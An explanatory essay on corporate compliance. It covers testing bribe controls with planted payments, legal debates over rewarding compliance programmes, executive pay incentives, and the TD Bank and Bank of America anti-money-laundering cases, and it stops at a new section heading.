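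Garrett and Mitchell suggest testing how employees abroad respond to a staged request for a bribe. They admit that some employees will feel distrusted, and think a legal duty to test would help because the company could say the law required the test. Companies can also submit sample complaints to their own hotlines and track what happens to each one. Soltes published a field test of corporate hotlines in 2020.

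### Thirty planted payments

Suppose the scanner company introduces a rule that finance staff must find out who owns a sales agent's business before paying it. Someone outside the finance department writes 30 false payment requests that the rule should expose. One is for a consultancy fee to a firm owned by a purchasing official's brother. The tester mixes them with real requests over three months and arranges for the bank to block any that get through. The staff catch 24 of the 30.

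The staff caught 24 of the 30 planted requests, or 80 per cent, but another 30 requests would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval allows for this by giving a range, calculated with a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The common Wilson method gives a range of 63 to 90 per cent here, so the staff may miss one bribe in ten of this kind, or more than one in three. If the company planted 120 requests and the staff caught 96, the rate would be the same, but the range would narrow to between 72 and 86 per cent.

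Suppose the board had decided beforehand that it wanted good evidence of a catch rate above 70 per cent. The lower end of the range is above 70 per cent only if the staff catch at least 26 of the 30, so catching 24 does not meet the standard. If the board had set no standard, it would probably have heard that the new rule stops four bribes in five.

The result leaves several other things open:

- *How much bribery there is.* The staff might catch 80 per cent of planted requests while sales managers pay most of their bribes in cash or through inflated discounts, which never reach the finance department.
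- *How well the staff catch real bribes.* A sales manager who knows the new rule will hide the owner's name better than the tester did.
- *How many honest payments they stop.* Staff who rejected every second request would catch plenty of bribes. The tester should also plant some honest requests, or count how many real ones the staff wrongly reject.
- *Whether each case counts separately.* If two clerks handled all 30 requests, the test is mostly about those two clerks, and the true range for the department is wider.
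- *Whether the rule made the difference.* The staff might have caught just as many without it.

The last of these needs a comparison. Suppose the company ran the same test in two regions before introducing the rule, and the staff in each caught 15 of 30. It then introduced the rule only in the north. In the second round, the northern staff caught 24 and the southern staff 18. The north improved by 30 percentage points, but the south improved by 10 without the rule, perhaps because bribery had been in the news. The best estimate of the rule's effect is the difference, 20 points.

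With so few requests, however, the 95 per cent range for that difference runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 54, so the rule may have had no effect. If the rates stayed the same, the company would need about 90 planted requests in each region in each round to exclude that possibility. A company with several hundred payments a month could run that many within a year. A small company might have to pool its tests with others.

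Even an inconclusive test of this kind is more informative than the share of employees who finished the course, which is the figure most companies use for training. Half of the firms in a survey that Soltes cites measured the effectiveness of their training that way. He compares it to judging teachers by how many exam papers their pupils hand in. Staff at the scanner company can retake the final quiz until they pass, so the share who finished would be close to 100 per cent whether the finance department caught 24 of the planted requests or 4.

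A harder quiz would show what employees had learned, but Soltes warns that knowing a policy better may not change their behaviour. The sales managers who pay the bribes already know that the code forbids bribery.

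## Choose what the law should reward

A company that ran the test with planted payments would learn roughly how many bribes its controls stop. The law could reward the company for having those controls, for their quality, for what they find, or for reporting an offence to the authorities. As the worked example showed, if the law rewards a company just for having a programme, a cosmetic one is the cheapest choice when the company gains from misconduct. Legal scholars disagree about the other three options, and some would rather require companies to monitor themselves than reward them for it.

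### Arlen and Kraakman's case for composite liability

Arlen and Kraakman want a liability rule to do five things, and they think strict liability does three of them better:

- *Make prices reflect harm.* A company that pays for all the harm its business causes has to charge more, so customers buy less of a harmful product. Under a negligence rule, a careful company leaves the cost of any remaining harm with its victims.
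- *Get companies to discipline their own staff.* A company can often identify a culprit more cheaply than the state can. A court that had to check whether the punishment was adequate would have to repeat the investigation.
- *Encourage preventive measures.* The right mix of pay rules and cash controls depends on details of the business that the company knows and a court does not.

Rules that depend on the company's care do better at the other two. They can overcome Arlen's perverse effect, in which a company avoids looking for misconduct because it would have to pay for what it found. They also make a company's threats to report its employees believable, because the company would face a further penalty if it stayed silent.

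Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour composite liability, with duties to monitor, investigate and report. A company that neglects these duties pays a high penalty, while one that fulfils them still pays a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the worked example, each case does 20 of harm and the effective programme raises the chance of detection to 0.5, so that fine is 40, compared with at least 100 for a company without the programme. The company expects to pay 20 per case either way, so it bears the full harm, and detecting more cases does not raise its expected fines.

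The reduction from 100 to 40 happens to match the 60 per cent reduction in the Sentencing Guidelines, but the right reduction depends on the programme. A programme that raised detection to only one case in four would justify a fine of 80, and a cosmetic one would justify no reduction. The Guidelines, however, give the same credit to every programme that a judge considers effective. Arlen and Kraakman think the Guidelines give companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report, and doubt that any single rule suits all corporate crimes.

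### Krawiec's case for modified strict liability

Krawiec replies that having a programme shows neither how much harm an offence did nor how likely it was to be detected, so a fine that depends on it will be set at the wrong level. She would keep strict liability and give no credit for merely having a programme. Companies would pay less if they reported offences and cooperated, or if their programme turned up information that led to the punishment of those responsible. The law would also stop the authorities from using a company's own audits against it if it cooperated with their investigation.

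The worked example can represent her rule if the cases that only the programme detects are treated separately. Suppose outsiders discover two in ten of the cases that remain under the effective programme, and the programme finds another three. With a 60 per cent reduction for those three, the company pays an average of 32 per case. Its overall result is −4.2, compared with −10.5 for the cosmetic programme, which finds no cases and so earns no reduction. If the company pays nothing for those three cases, the average falls to 20 and the overall result is −3, the same as under the composite rule.

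The two rules can thus give a company the same incentive, but the composite rule requires a court to judge how good the programme was. Under Krawiec's rule, the court instead has to establish who discovered the offence first and what the company then did, which it can usually do from dates and documents. Her rule is harsher on a company whose good programme missed a case, because that company pays 100 instead of 40. The incentive under her rule also depends more on the size of the discount. With complete protection, a programme is worth buying if it prevents more than 20 per cent of misconduct, but with a 60 per cent reduction it has to prevent about 64 per cent.

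### Protected audits and very large fines

Arlen and Kraakman doubt that the law can protect a company from the consequences of its own monitoring. A prosecutor who may not use an audit in court can still learn from it where to look, and an employee who has read it can call the authorities. Krawiec answers that criminal courts already exclude illegally obtained evidence, along with anything the police found because of it. The comparison supports her argument, but a judge enforcing an audit privilege would have to trace how the information travelled through a company, while a judge deciding whether to exclude police evidence usually has to reconstruct only what the police did.

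By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states protected environmental audits in some form. Krawiec cites a study in which more than three-quarters of the companies surveyed said they carried out audits whether or not such a law existed. Most of them also failed to report violations even where the law protected the audit. These laws therefore seem to have changed little. The study also weakens the argument that companies will not audit without protection, although it relies on what companies said and did not measure how thorough their audits were.

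Arlen and Kraakman's other objection concerns misconduct that the authorities rarely discover. If the authorities detected one case in a hundred, a strict rule with protected audits would need a fine of 20 ÷ 0.01, or 2,000, which is two hundred times what the company gained. Krawiec says that rules based on care have the same problem, and the worked example largely supports this. To make the effective programme cheaper than having none, the strict rule needs a fine above about 1,220, and the composite rule needs one above 1,300 for companies that lack a programme. Under the composite rule, however, only negligent companies pay that amount, and a company with an effective programme pays 40. This matters if a very large fine would bankrupt a company and cost innocent employees their jobs.

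### How leniency can increase misconduct

Both sides of this debate want to reduce penalties for companies that cooperate. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, argue that such reductions can increase the harm companies do. A company will cooperate only if doing so leaves it better off. A reduction large enough to persuade it also lowers the penalty it can expect for misconduct, and the company can plan for this before it does anything wrong.

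In their model, a company divides its resources between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. If *b* and *h* are the shares it puts into each, then:

profit = 4√*b* + 3√*h* − fine

harm = 15√*h*

The square roots mean that each extra unit of either activity adds less than the one before. With no fine, the company puts 36 per cent of its resources into the harmful activity, earns 1.8 from it, and causes harm of 9.

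The model then runs over many periods. In each one, the authorities have a 40 per cent chance of detecting the misconduct. If they detect it, the misconduct stops and the company pays a fixed share of everything it has gained, with interest. The company can adopt a programme that raises the chance of detection. Each extra five percentage points earns a 10 per cent discount on the fine, up to 40 per cent. Alternatively, the law can offer a discount for self-reporting, and the company decides in each period whether to confess or continue the misconduct.

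The table shows how each policy changes total expected harm compared with the same fine without a discount. The required programme raises the chance of detection to 60 per cent.

| Fine as a share of the gain | Voluntary programme with discount | Required programme, no discount | Self-reporting, 50% discount | Self-reporting, 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | +22% | −28% | +17% | +47% |
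| One-third | −17% | −28% | −2% | −1% |
| One-sixth | 0 (company declines) | −28% | −1% | −1% |

In the first row, the voluntary programme ends the misconduct a third sooner. But the discount makes misconduct so much more profitable that the company devotes 16.8 per cent of its resources to it instead of 5.9 per cent. With a 50 per cent discount for self-reporting, the company commits misconduct for two periods and then confesses, unless it is caught first. When the opportunity for misconduct lasts only one period, neither discount can reduce the harm, because detection comes too late to shorten the misconduct. Raising the fine from one-third of the gain to two-thirds cuts harm by 46 per cent, more than any policy in the table.

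The percentages come from invented numbers, and two assumptions produce most of the effect. First, the fine is always smaller than the gain, so misconduct is profitable even for a company that is certain to be caught. If the authorities took back the whole gain with interest, without any discount, the company in this model would commit no misconduct. Second, the programme detects misconduct but doesn't prevent it, whereas in Arlen and Kraakman's analysis the main benefit of monitoring is that it stops employees from doing things the company would like to prevent. The model therefore fits the scanner company's bribes much better than its purchasing manager's kickbacks. It also leaves out the money that authorities save when companies report themselves, as Admati and colleagues acknowledge.

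It is hard to establish how often fines fall below the gain from misconduct. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies ever come to light. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* describes PG&E, a Californian utility that pleaded guilty to causing deaths in a fire. PG&E paid the maximum criminal penalty of $3.4 million, or less than $42,000 for each person killed. The case is good evidence that criminal fines can be very low, but weaker evidence that the misconduct was profitable, because civil claims over fires had already driven PG&E into bankruptcy.

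### How pay and indemnities absorb a penalty

Admati and colleagues also show how a company's pay contracts can undo part of a fine's effect. The manager in their model receives 0.4 per cent of profits, which is just enough to make him use all the company's resources. A fine equal to about 13 per cent of the gain reduces the harmful activity from 36 to 26 per cent of resources, and harm from 9 to 7.65. But the manager now earns less for his effort, so he leaves some resources idle. The shareholders restore his effort by raising his share to 0.42 per cent, and harm rises to 8.17. The new contract undoes almost two-fifths of the reduction in harm, although the shareholders may only have wanted him to work harder.

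Fining the manager instead can fail to deter misconduct if the company promises to reimburse him. Suppose he faces a fine of 0.04, twice his pay, for any serious misconduct. If the shareholders used a larger share of profits to make the misconduct worthwhile for him, they would have to give him about 9.3 per cent. That would cost them 0.44, which is more than the roughly 0.43 the misconduct is worth to them by the model's equations. Promising to reimburse the fine would have the same effect on him and cost them only 0.04.

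Companies cannot openly promise to pay managers for breaking the law, but they routinely indemnify them against legal claims or buy them insurance. Delaware law excludes deliberate crime and fraud from this protection, but according to Admati and colleagues, the exclusion applies only after a final, unappealable judgment, which courts rarely reach. Admati and colleagues accept that indemnities also protect honest managers from frivolous lawsuits.

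A fine that depends on results can backfire too. Suppose the law sets the fine at 15 per cent of the total harm, and the company finds a free way to make each unit of misconduct a fifth less harmful. The company will use it because it lowers the fine on each unit. But the lower fine also makes misconduct more profitable, so the company more than doubles the share of resources it devotes to misconduct, and total harm rises by about a quarter.

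### Requiring instead of rewarding

Admati and colleagues would prefer higher fines to any of these discounts. Where fines cannot rise, *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the paper, recommends compulsory monitoring, whistleblower programmes and reporting duties with proper audits. These measures make detection more likely without making misconduct more attractive. American power plants, for instance, must report their emissions of the main pollutants every hour and face a penalty if they have no system for doing so.

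The required programme in the table reduces harm by 28 per cent at every level of fine, but only because the model assumes the programme works. An inspector can check a meter on a chimney much more easily than a company's search for bribes. A company can adopt a cosmetic programme in response to a legal duty as well as a reward, although under a duty it gets no discount for doing so.

A duty does reduce the need for very large fines. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, point out that the law can punish a company for failing to monitor even if no other offence has occurred. If the authorities detect one offence in a hundred and the fine for misconduct stays at 100, the company is 15 better off without the effective programme. If inspectors visited half of all companies, a penalty above 30 for lacking one would remove that advantage. If they recognised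 only half of the cosmetic programmes they saw, the penalty would have to exceed 58. Both penalties are far below the fines of more than 1,200 that the other rules required.

American prosecutors already impose duties of this kind, but usually on one company at a time, in settlements reached after a crime. Arlen and Kahan think that general duties announced in advance are nearly always better. They make an exception for companies that would benefit from more monitoring but whose senior managers benefit personally from keeping it weak. A fine on the company may not change such managers' behaviour. In these cases, the settlement should give precise duties to named people or move control to outside directors or an independent monitor. Arlen and Kahan see less need for this if the managers reported the offence before anyone threatened to expose it, or if the company has since changed hands.

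Programmes built in response to one case may also fail to prevent the next one. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, says that companies concentrate on where enforcement has been most active, which is often not where their own main risks lie. In 2012, the bank HSBC paid $1.256 billion under an agreement to avoid prosecution over money laundering. A year after that agreement expired, it agreed to pay more than $100 million to settle fraud charges.

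### How large a discount can safely be

In the worked example, the discount on the fine should not exceed 80 per cent. With the effective programme in place, each remaining case earns the company 10 and costs it an average fine of 50. A larger discount would bring the average fine below 10, making the remaining cases profitable. The company would then have no reason to improve its programme, and some reason to let it get worse as long as it kept the credit.

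Taking away the gain as well raises the limit to 90 per cent, but a limit remains because the company still keeps the gain from the half of cases that nobody discovers. A complete waiver of the fine would be safe only if the authorities took twice the gain from each case they learned about.

These limits apply to a discount on every case that comes to light. Suppose instead that the company gets the discount only if it reports a case before outsiders know about it. The two cases in ten that outsiders discover still bring the full fine, which averages 20 per case across all ten, so misconduct loses money even if the company pays nothing for the cases it reports. Once outsiders discover fewer than one case in ten, misconduct can become profitable.

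The company also has to prefer reporting to silence. If it finds a case and thinks there is a one in four chance of it coming out anyway, only a discount above 75 per cent will persuade it to report. Whistleblower programmes raise that chance, so the authorities can offer a smaller discount.

### What current policies reward

The Justice Department rewards self-reporting with a promise not to prosecute. On this point, its Department-wide policy of March 2026 takes the same approach as a revision of May 2025. A report generally counts as voluntary only if disclosure was not already imminent, and the company still has to give up the gains from its misconduct. In the worked example, a reward on these terms is safe as long as outsiders discover enough cases by themselves.

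The federal prosecutors for the Southern District of New York, who handle many Wall Street cases, went further in 2026 with a self-disclosure programme for financial crimes. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that a company which reports itself and cooperates faces no prosecution, financial penalty or outside monitor, even if the media have already reported the offence. Admati and colleagues, citing a press report, add that the company can also avoid forfeiting its gains, and can qualify even if senior leaders took part. The company must make "reasonable best efforts" to compensate victims.

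This programme rewards a company for confessing to what the authorities may already know. In the worked example, it waives the fine on every detected case, including the two in ten whose fines kept misconduct unprofitable. Having to pay compensation could replace the lost deterrent where a fraud has identifiable victims with measurable losses. It would deter money laundering much less, because there may be nobody to come forward and claim.

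The United Kingdom rewards the quality of the programme. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created an offence of failure to prevent fraud, which took effect on 1 September 2025. A large organisation commits this offence if an employee, agent or other person acting for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud. The organisation has a complete defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

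This is negligence-based liability aimed mainly at organisational misconduct, where organisations have the strongest incentive to build a cosmetic programme. A complete defence also rewards them more than the American sentencing credit does, so courts have to be better at recognising cosmetic programmes. Because the organisation has to prove that its procedures were reasonable, fewer cosmetic programmes should succeed as a defence, though some good ones may fail as well.

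### Choosing between them

| What earns the reward | What someone has to judge | Cheapest way to earn it | When to choose it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a programme | Whether the parts exist | Buy the parts | Only if the organisation loses from the misconduct anyway | Some American harassment rulings |
| A good programme | Whether it works | A convincing imitation | Officials can test it, and the discount leaves misconduct unprofitable | US Sentencing Guidelines; UK failure to prevent fraud |
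| A programme that found the offence and led to punishment | Who found it first, and who was punished | Report minor cases and blame junior staff | Outsiders discover enough cases to make misconduct unprofitable by themselves | Krawiec's proposal |
| Self-reporting | When the company reported, and how fully | Wait until exposure is close | Only for reports made before outsiders know, with the gain taken away | US Justice Department; more generously, the Southern District of New York |
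| Nothing: the law requires monitoring | Whether the company does it | Paperwork | Fines cannot exceed the gain, or detection is rare, and inspectors can check the work | Power-plant emissions |

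## Set budgets, pay and personal liability

Managers decide how much a company spends on compliance, and their interests may differ from the company's. They can also weaken a programme without deciding to break the law. Suppose the scanner company's finance director freezes all overheads for three years while sales grow by half. The compliance officer asks for two more investigators and gets none, because no other department got extra staff either. When she holds up a suspicious payment, the sales director can release it. The compliance officer's bonus depends on the year's profit, so she would lose money by blocking a large contract. These are ordinary management decisions, but they leave her with too few staff and little reason to use the authority she has.

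### Why managers with shares spend too little

Most large American companies pay their executives partly in shares to make them care about the owners' wealth. Armour, Gordon and Min (2018), in *Short-Changing Compliance*, argue that this gives executives a reason to spend too little on compliance. A programme costs money now but saves money years later, when the authorities would otherwise have discovered misconduct. At Wells Fargo, for example, employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and abuses of this kind went on for nearly a decade. An executive who expects to sell her shares in three years bears the cost of a programme but may miss the saving.

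This matters because investors cannot see the saving, so they do not pay more for the shares today. Companies disclose little or nothing about their compliance work, and Armour and colleagues think managers prefer it that way. A programme is most valuable to a company that is prone to misconduct, so investors take heavy spending on one as a sign that the company has a lot of misconduct to prevent.

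In an invented example, half the companies in an industry are risky and can expect future fines of 12, while the other half can expect 2. A programme costs 2 and halves the fines, so only the risky companies would gain by buying it. Investors know these figures but can't tell which companies are risky. They see the programme's cost in a company's profits, but learn what the money bought only if the company discloses it.

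| Choice at a risky company | Cost to owners who keep their shares | Cost investors allow for when the manager sells |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 12 | 7 |
| Programme, disclosed | 8 | 8 |
| Programme, not disclosed | 8 | 9 |

The 7 is the average for all companies, and the 9 is that average plus the cost of the programme. A manager who sells early therefore does best without a programme, although this costs the remaining owners 4 more. If over 60 per cent of companies were risky, some would gain by disclosing. But investors would then think better of the companies that did not disclose, which would give the remaining risky ones a reason not to.

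Share options add another bias, because their holder gains when the share price rises but loses nothing more once it falls below the price at which they can buy. Suppose a company has a one in five chance of a scandal, and its shares will be worth 80 if the scandal happens and 110 if it doesn't. A compliance programme that prevents the scandal and costs 3 a share raises the average share value from 104 to 107. But for an executive with an option to buy at 100, it lowers the average gain from 8 to 7.

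### Why directors do not correct it

The board is supposed to correct managers' mistakes. Until the 1990s, companies usually paid outside directors a fixed fee, and critics complained that this gave them little reason to challenge anyone. Companies responded by paying directors in shares too. Armour, Gordon and Min write in *Directors' Rewards* that an outside director at a large public company usually receives about $250,000, some 60 per cent of it in shares. They argue that directors now share the managers' bias.

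The size of this effect is uncertain. David Yermack, a finance scholar, estimated that a director's wealth rose by 11 cents for every $1,000 increase in the company's value. At that rate, a programme that saved the company $100 million would be worth $11,000 to a director. Yermack still considered directors' incentives significant, because an ordinary swing in the share price changed a director's expected wealth by about $285,000. Directors also tend to keep their shares until about a year after they leave the board, so a new director may have a longer horizon than the executives. There is stronger evidence that directors gain little from insisting on compliance than that owning shares leads them to oppose it.

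The law puts little pressure on directors. They breach the *Caremark* duty only when their oversight fails so completely that it casts doubt on their good faith, and courts treat the amount a board spends on compliance as a business decision.

Armour and colleagues would make directors liable for less extreme failures, but limit their liability to a proportionate part of their share-based pay. If "proportionate" meant the same percentage that shareholders lost, a director who received $1 million in shares would repay $100,000 after a scandal that cut the share price by 10 per cent, even if she had already sold the shares. The limit is meant to stop boards from overspending on compliance and candidates from refusing to serve. Courts could adopt the idea by revising *Caremark*, or shareholders could demand it before approving directors' pay. In *Directors' Rewards*, Armour and colleagues prefer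 a company by-law that sends disputes to a private process outside court.

The proposal assumes that compliance failures eventually hurt shareholders, as they did at Wells Fargo. It would do little to deter misconduct that remains profitable after fines, because a director who loses money only when shareholders do has no financial reason to stop it.

### TD Bank's cost ceiling

American banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In October 2024 TD Bank, which belongs to a Canadian group, pleaded guilty to breaking this law and to a money-laundering conspiracy. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), its senior executives had repeatedly enforced a mandate, known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm", that budgets stay level from one year to the next. If a bank's transactions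 grow by 7 per cent a year and its compliance budget stays flat, after ten years it spends about half as much on checking each transaction.

TD Bank's monitoring software looked for set patterns, called scenarios. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, TD added no new scenarios from 2014 to 2022, although it launched new products and knew of gaps. It intentionally left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a network for payments such as wages and bills. From 1 January 2018 to 12 April 2024, 92 per cent of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored. The IRS press release *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* puts the value of those transactions at about $18.3 trillion and adds that TD postponed and cancelled projects that would have improved its controls.

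The executives who enforced the ceiling knew about the problems. Federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors had also identified concerns about the monitoring, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. TD had been under an earlier FinCEN order since September 2013, according to Mondaq's *TD Bank to Pay Historic $3 Billion Over AML Compliance Violations*. JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* reports that FinCEN found the bank consistently chose the least costly response to compliance problems, and that it criticised the officer responsible for daily compliance. TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements, not everything in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), according to that order.

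TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and three regulators. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion of this and said the bank had wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. Regulators also capped the bank's American assets. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) suggested the cap might damage TD's share price more than the fines. If so, the cap is a useful penalty for executives who hold shares, because their shares lose value as soon as investors expect slower growth.

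### Bank of America's threshold

On 13 October 2026, FinCEN announced a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted wilfully violating the same law from January 2018 to July 2025. To establish wilfulness, FinCEN has to show reckless disregard or wilful blindness, but not that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive.

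Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) describes how the bank's software selected alerts for investigators. It gave each alert points and grouped the alerts by customer. A group became a case only if it reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank originally set this threshold by judgement and kept it until December 2023. In tests, 38 to 45 per cent of groups just below 20 points warranted a report to FinCEN, which suggests that the threshold was much too high.

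In 2021 the bank revised the points and, on balance, lowered them. It described the aim as "case load reduction" and treated some loss of reports as "permissible". In 2023 its head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps, and the second test found that the software was working as intended. When the bank did lower the threshold, it expected to investigate twice as many cases and need about 750 more staff. A search of past activity then found nearly 8,900 missing reports, covering almost $4 billion.

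FinCEN concluded that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. If each of the 750 people had cost $150,000 a year, the bank would have saved about $675 million from 2018 through 2023. A bank that put its chance of a $1.2 billion penalty below about 56 per cent would then have expected to save money by waiting. The real saving may have been smaller, since the bank might have needed fewer people in the earlier years.

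Compliance staff also had trouble getting the bank to stop risky business. In 2022 they recommended closing the accounts of an online car-auction company after more than 100 money-laundering cases. The client's relationship managers called it "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. Between October 2020 and May 2025, this company and a similar one received suspicious money orders worth more than $660 million.

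A large compliance budget can still be too small for the work. Bank of America said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime (ETV Bharat, *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine*, 2026). Yet in 2024 it had 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned to them (Crowley and Priamursky, *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, 2026).

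### Cosmetic by choice or starved by routine

Both banks probably underfunded their programmes at first as a matter of routine budgeting, rather than as a deliberate sham. TD's ceiling was a general rule about costs, and Bank of America's threshold may have started as an honest guess. But routine budgeting is a much weaker explanation when underfunding continues after managers have received a clear warning.

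The 2013 order came before TD's whole period of flat spending, so the bank knew throughout that regulators took its monitoring seriously. Executives may have believed at first that cheap repairs were enough, but that explanation is less plausible for later years, and the bank excluded whole classes of transactions on purpose. At Bank of America, the clearest signs of choice are the decision to accept fewer reports in 2021 and the repeated test in 2023. These suggest that some managers would rather miss reports than pay to find them, though they don't prove that the bank wanted to help criminals.

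Whether managers under-resourced a compliance programme out of habit or by choice matters most for punishing individuals. Either way, an overseer has to change the programme's resources to repair it, and an order to improve may not bring about that change. UBS Financial Services accepted a $125 million penalty in August 2026, largely because it had failed to make changes after a 2018 order, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026).

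### Deferred pay and clawback

A company can delay part of an executive's pay, or take pay back after misconduct comes to light (a clawback). Either measure gives executives a reason to think about later penalties, but only if it lasts long enough. A TD executive who kept costs flat in 2014 and whose bonus was delayed by five years would have received it in 2019, five years before the bank pleaded guilty.

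When Armour and colleagues wrote *Directors' Rewards*, existing clawbacks applied after a company corrected its accounts, which a compliance failure may never require. A better trigger would be a regulator's finding or a penalty above a set amount. The board would still have to enforce the clawback against colleagues, so the contract should make repayment automatic or give the decision to someone else. A company can also undo part of the clawback's effect by raising the manager's pay, as in Admati and colleagues' model. Executives may leave for a competitor with easier terms, as Salomon's traders did.

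### Minimum resources

A regulator could require a minimum number of staff for each thousand alerts. This is closer to the actual work than a minimum budget, which a company might spend on software that produces alerts nobody reads. At CommunityBank of Texas, analysts reviewed more than 100 alerts a day and skipped the supporting documents, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and OCC Penalize Texas-Based Bank for AML Violations*. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than five minutes for each alert. The bank paid a penalty that FinCEN set at $8 million.

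A bank can satisfy a staffing ratio by raising the threshold until its existing analysts can cope, so the regulator has to check the cases that the threshold excludes. It can require the bank to investigate a random sample of cases just below the threshold and to lower the threshold if too many of them are suspicious. The bank would then have to match its staffing to its risks, but it could still choose the cheapest way to do so.

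### A compliance officer who reports to the board

If a compliance officer reports only to the head of sales or finance, bad news may go no further. Direct access to the board helps, but it is already in the Sentencing Guidelines, and a title or reporting line cannot make an officer independent. At Bank of America, a senior person in financial crime control ordered the repeated test, and risks persisted even after staff had raised them with the officer responsible for compliance.

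The board should therefore set the compliance officer's pay, approve any dismissal, and meet the officer without other executives present. It should also require those who want to keep risky business to justify it. For example, if compliance staff recommend closing an account, the bank could close it unless a committee independent of sales records its reasons for keeping it. Under that rule, someone would have had to sign off on keeping the car-auction company. The rule would fail if the committee approved every exception, so the board needs to know how often it approves them.

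### Personal liability for executives

Fines on a company fall on its shareholders, many of whom knew nothing about the misconduct. Executives have more reason to act if they risk losing their own money or careers. But most penalties against individuals require proof of intent, and Armour and colleagues point out that knowledge in a large company is spread among many people, sometimes deliberately. An executive who fears prosecution may ask fewer questions to avoid learning about misconduct.

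FinCEN has sometimes overcome this by relying on warnings the person had received. It took action against a bank's chief operational risk officer, who had held the job until 2014, because he had notice of problems such as a cap on alerts and failed to act properly, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Penalizes Individual Banker for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program Failures*. In another case, it fined Gyanendra Kumar Asre $100,000 and banned him from working in covered financial institutions for five years because, it said, he had let millions of dollars in high-risk transactions go through without the required controls.

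Personal liability for compliance failures can punish the wrong person. A compliance officer usually leaves the clearest record of having known about a problem, while the executive who refused to fund the programme properly may have left none. Liability would then discourage good people from becoming compliance officers. A company could prevent this by requiring the officer to state each year what resources the programme needs, and the chief executive to sign any refusal. The signed refusal would give the authorities evidence of what the chief executive knew and give the officer some protection.

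Krawiec warns that directors' liability cannot replace the organisation's own. One reason, drawn from her wider argument, is that if only individuals are liable, the organisation can keep the profit from misconduct, replace those individuals and compensate their successors for the risk. Personal liability works better alongside organisational liability, particularly where managers gain from misconduct that costs the owners money.

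### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees often know about misconduct before the authorities do. Since 2010, American law has promised people who report securities violations 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in cases above $1 million. A large reward can make up for a lost career, which protection from dismissal alone may not do.

In the worked example from the penalty calculation, if rewards led whistleblowers to report more than 15 per cent of the cases that would otherwise stay hidden, the effective programme would become the cheapest choice, even if courts gave credit for any programme. The calculation assumes that employees know about the misconduct equally well under either programme, and that false reports cost nothing.

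Rewards can also tempt employees to go straight to the government before the company can correct a mistake, or to delay reporting while the case and the likely reward grow. Requiring an internal report first would give the company a chance to correct the mistake, but it would expose the employee to retaliation. A better rule would let employees choose where to report first, but count the date of an internal report as the date of their claim.

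At TD, regulators and internal auditors already knew about weaknesses in the monitoring, so a whistleblower who reported the same facts might have changed little. Whistleblowers help most when they can tell the authorities something new, such as that managers refused a request for more staff or repeated a test after an unwelcome result.

### Figures to request

An overseer can ask for most of the following figures without reading individual case files. These are for a bank, but other companies have equivalents. The scanner company, for instance, could count payments to sales agents instead of transactions.

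| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compliance money and staff requested and approved each year, beside the volume of business | Whether the budget follows the risk or a cost ceiling |
| Share of transactions that no control examines, and who approved each exclusion | Gaps that a report on the monitored part would hide |
| Share of sampled cases just below the threshold that prove suspicious | Whether the company set the threshold to suit its staffing |
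| Alerts per analyst per day, and the number and age of unassigned alerts | Whether anyone has time to investigate |
| Share of investigations that began with a subpoena or another outside prompt | How much the company relies on others to find misconduct |
| Every test of the controls, including repeated tests | Whether managers discard unwelcome results |
| Recommendations to stop business, how many managers overruled, and the revenue involved | Whether compliance staff have real authority |
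| Audit findings open for more than a year, and the cost of fixing them | Which known problems managers have chosen to keep |
| When executives and directors can sell their shares, and how much pay the company has actually taken back | Whether their horizon extends to the likely date of discovery |

An overseer needs figures from more than one year. If alerts per analyst fall by half from one year to the next, the company may have doubled its staff or raised the threshold for alerts. To tell which, the overseer needs staff numbers for both years, the date of every threshold change, and a sample of the cases that no longer reach an analyst.

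## Choose who checks and who pays them

An overseer who gets these figures from a company still has to find out whether they are true, and in many industries the company chooses and pays the person who checks. Suppose the scanner company hires an audit firm to test its payments to sales agents, and the firm earns $60,000 a year in profit from the contract. If the auditors expect to keep the client for five years, reporting the bribes puts $300,000 at risk. A mild report hurts them only if somebody else later exposes the bribes and asks why the auditors missed them. A reputation for mild reports may also attract other clients with something to hide.

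### The Gujarat experiment

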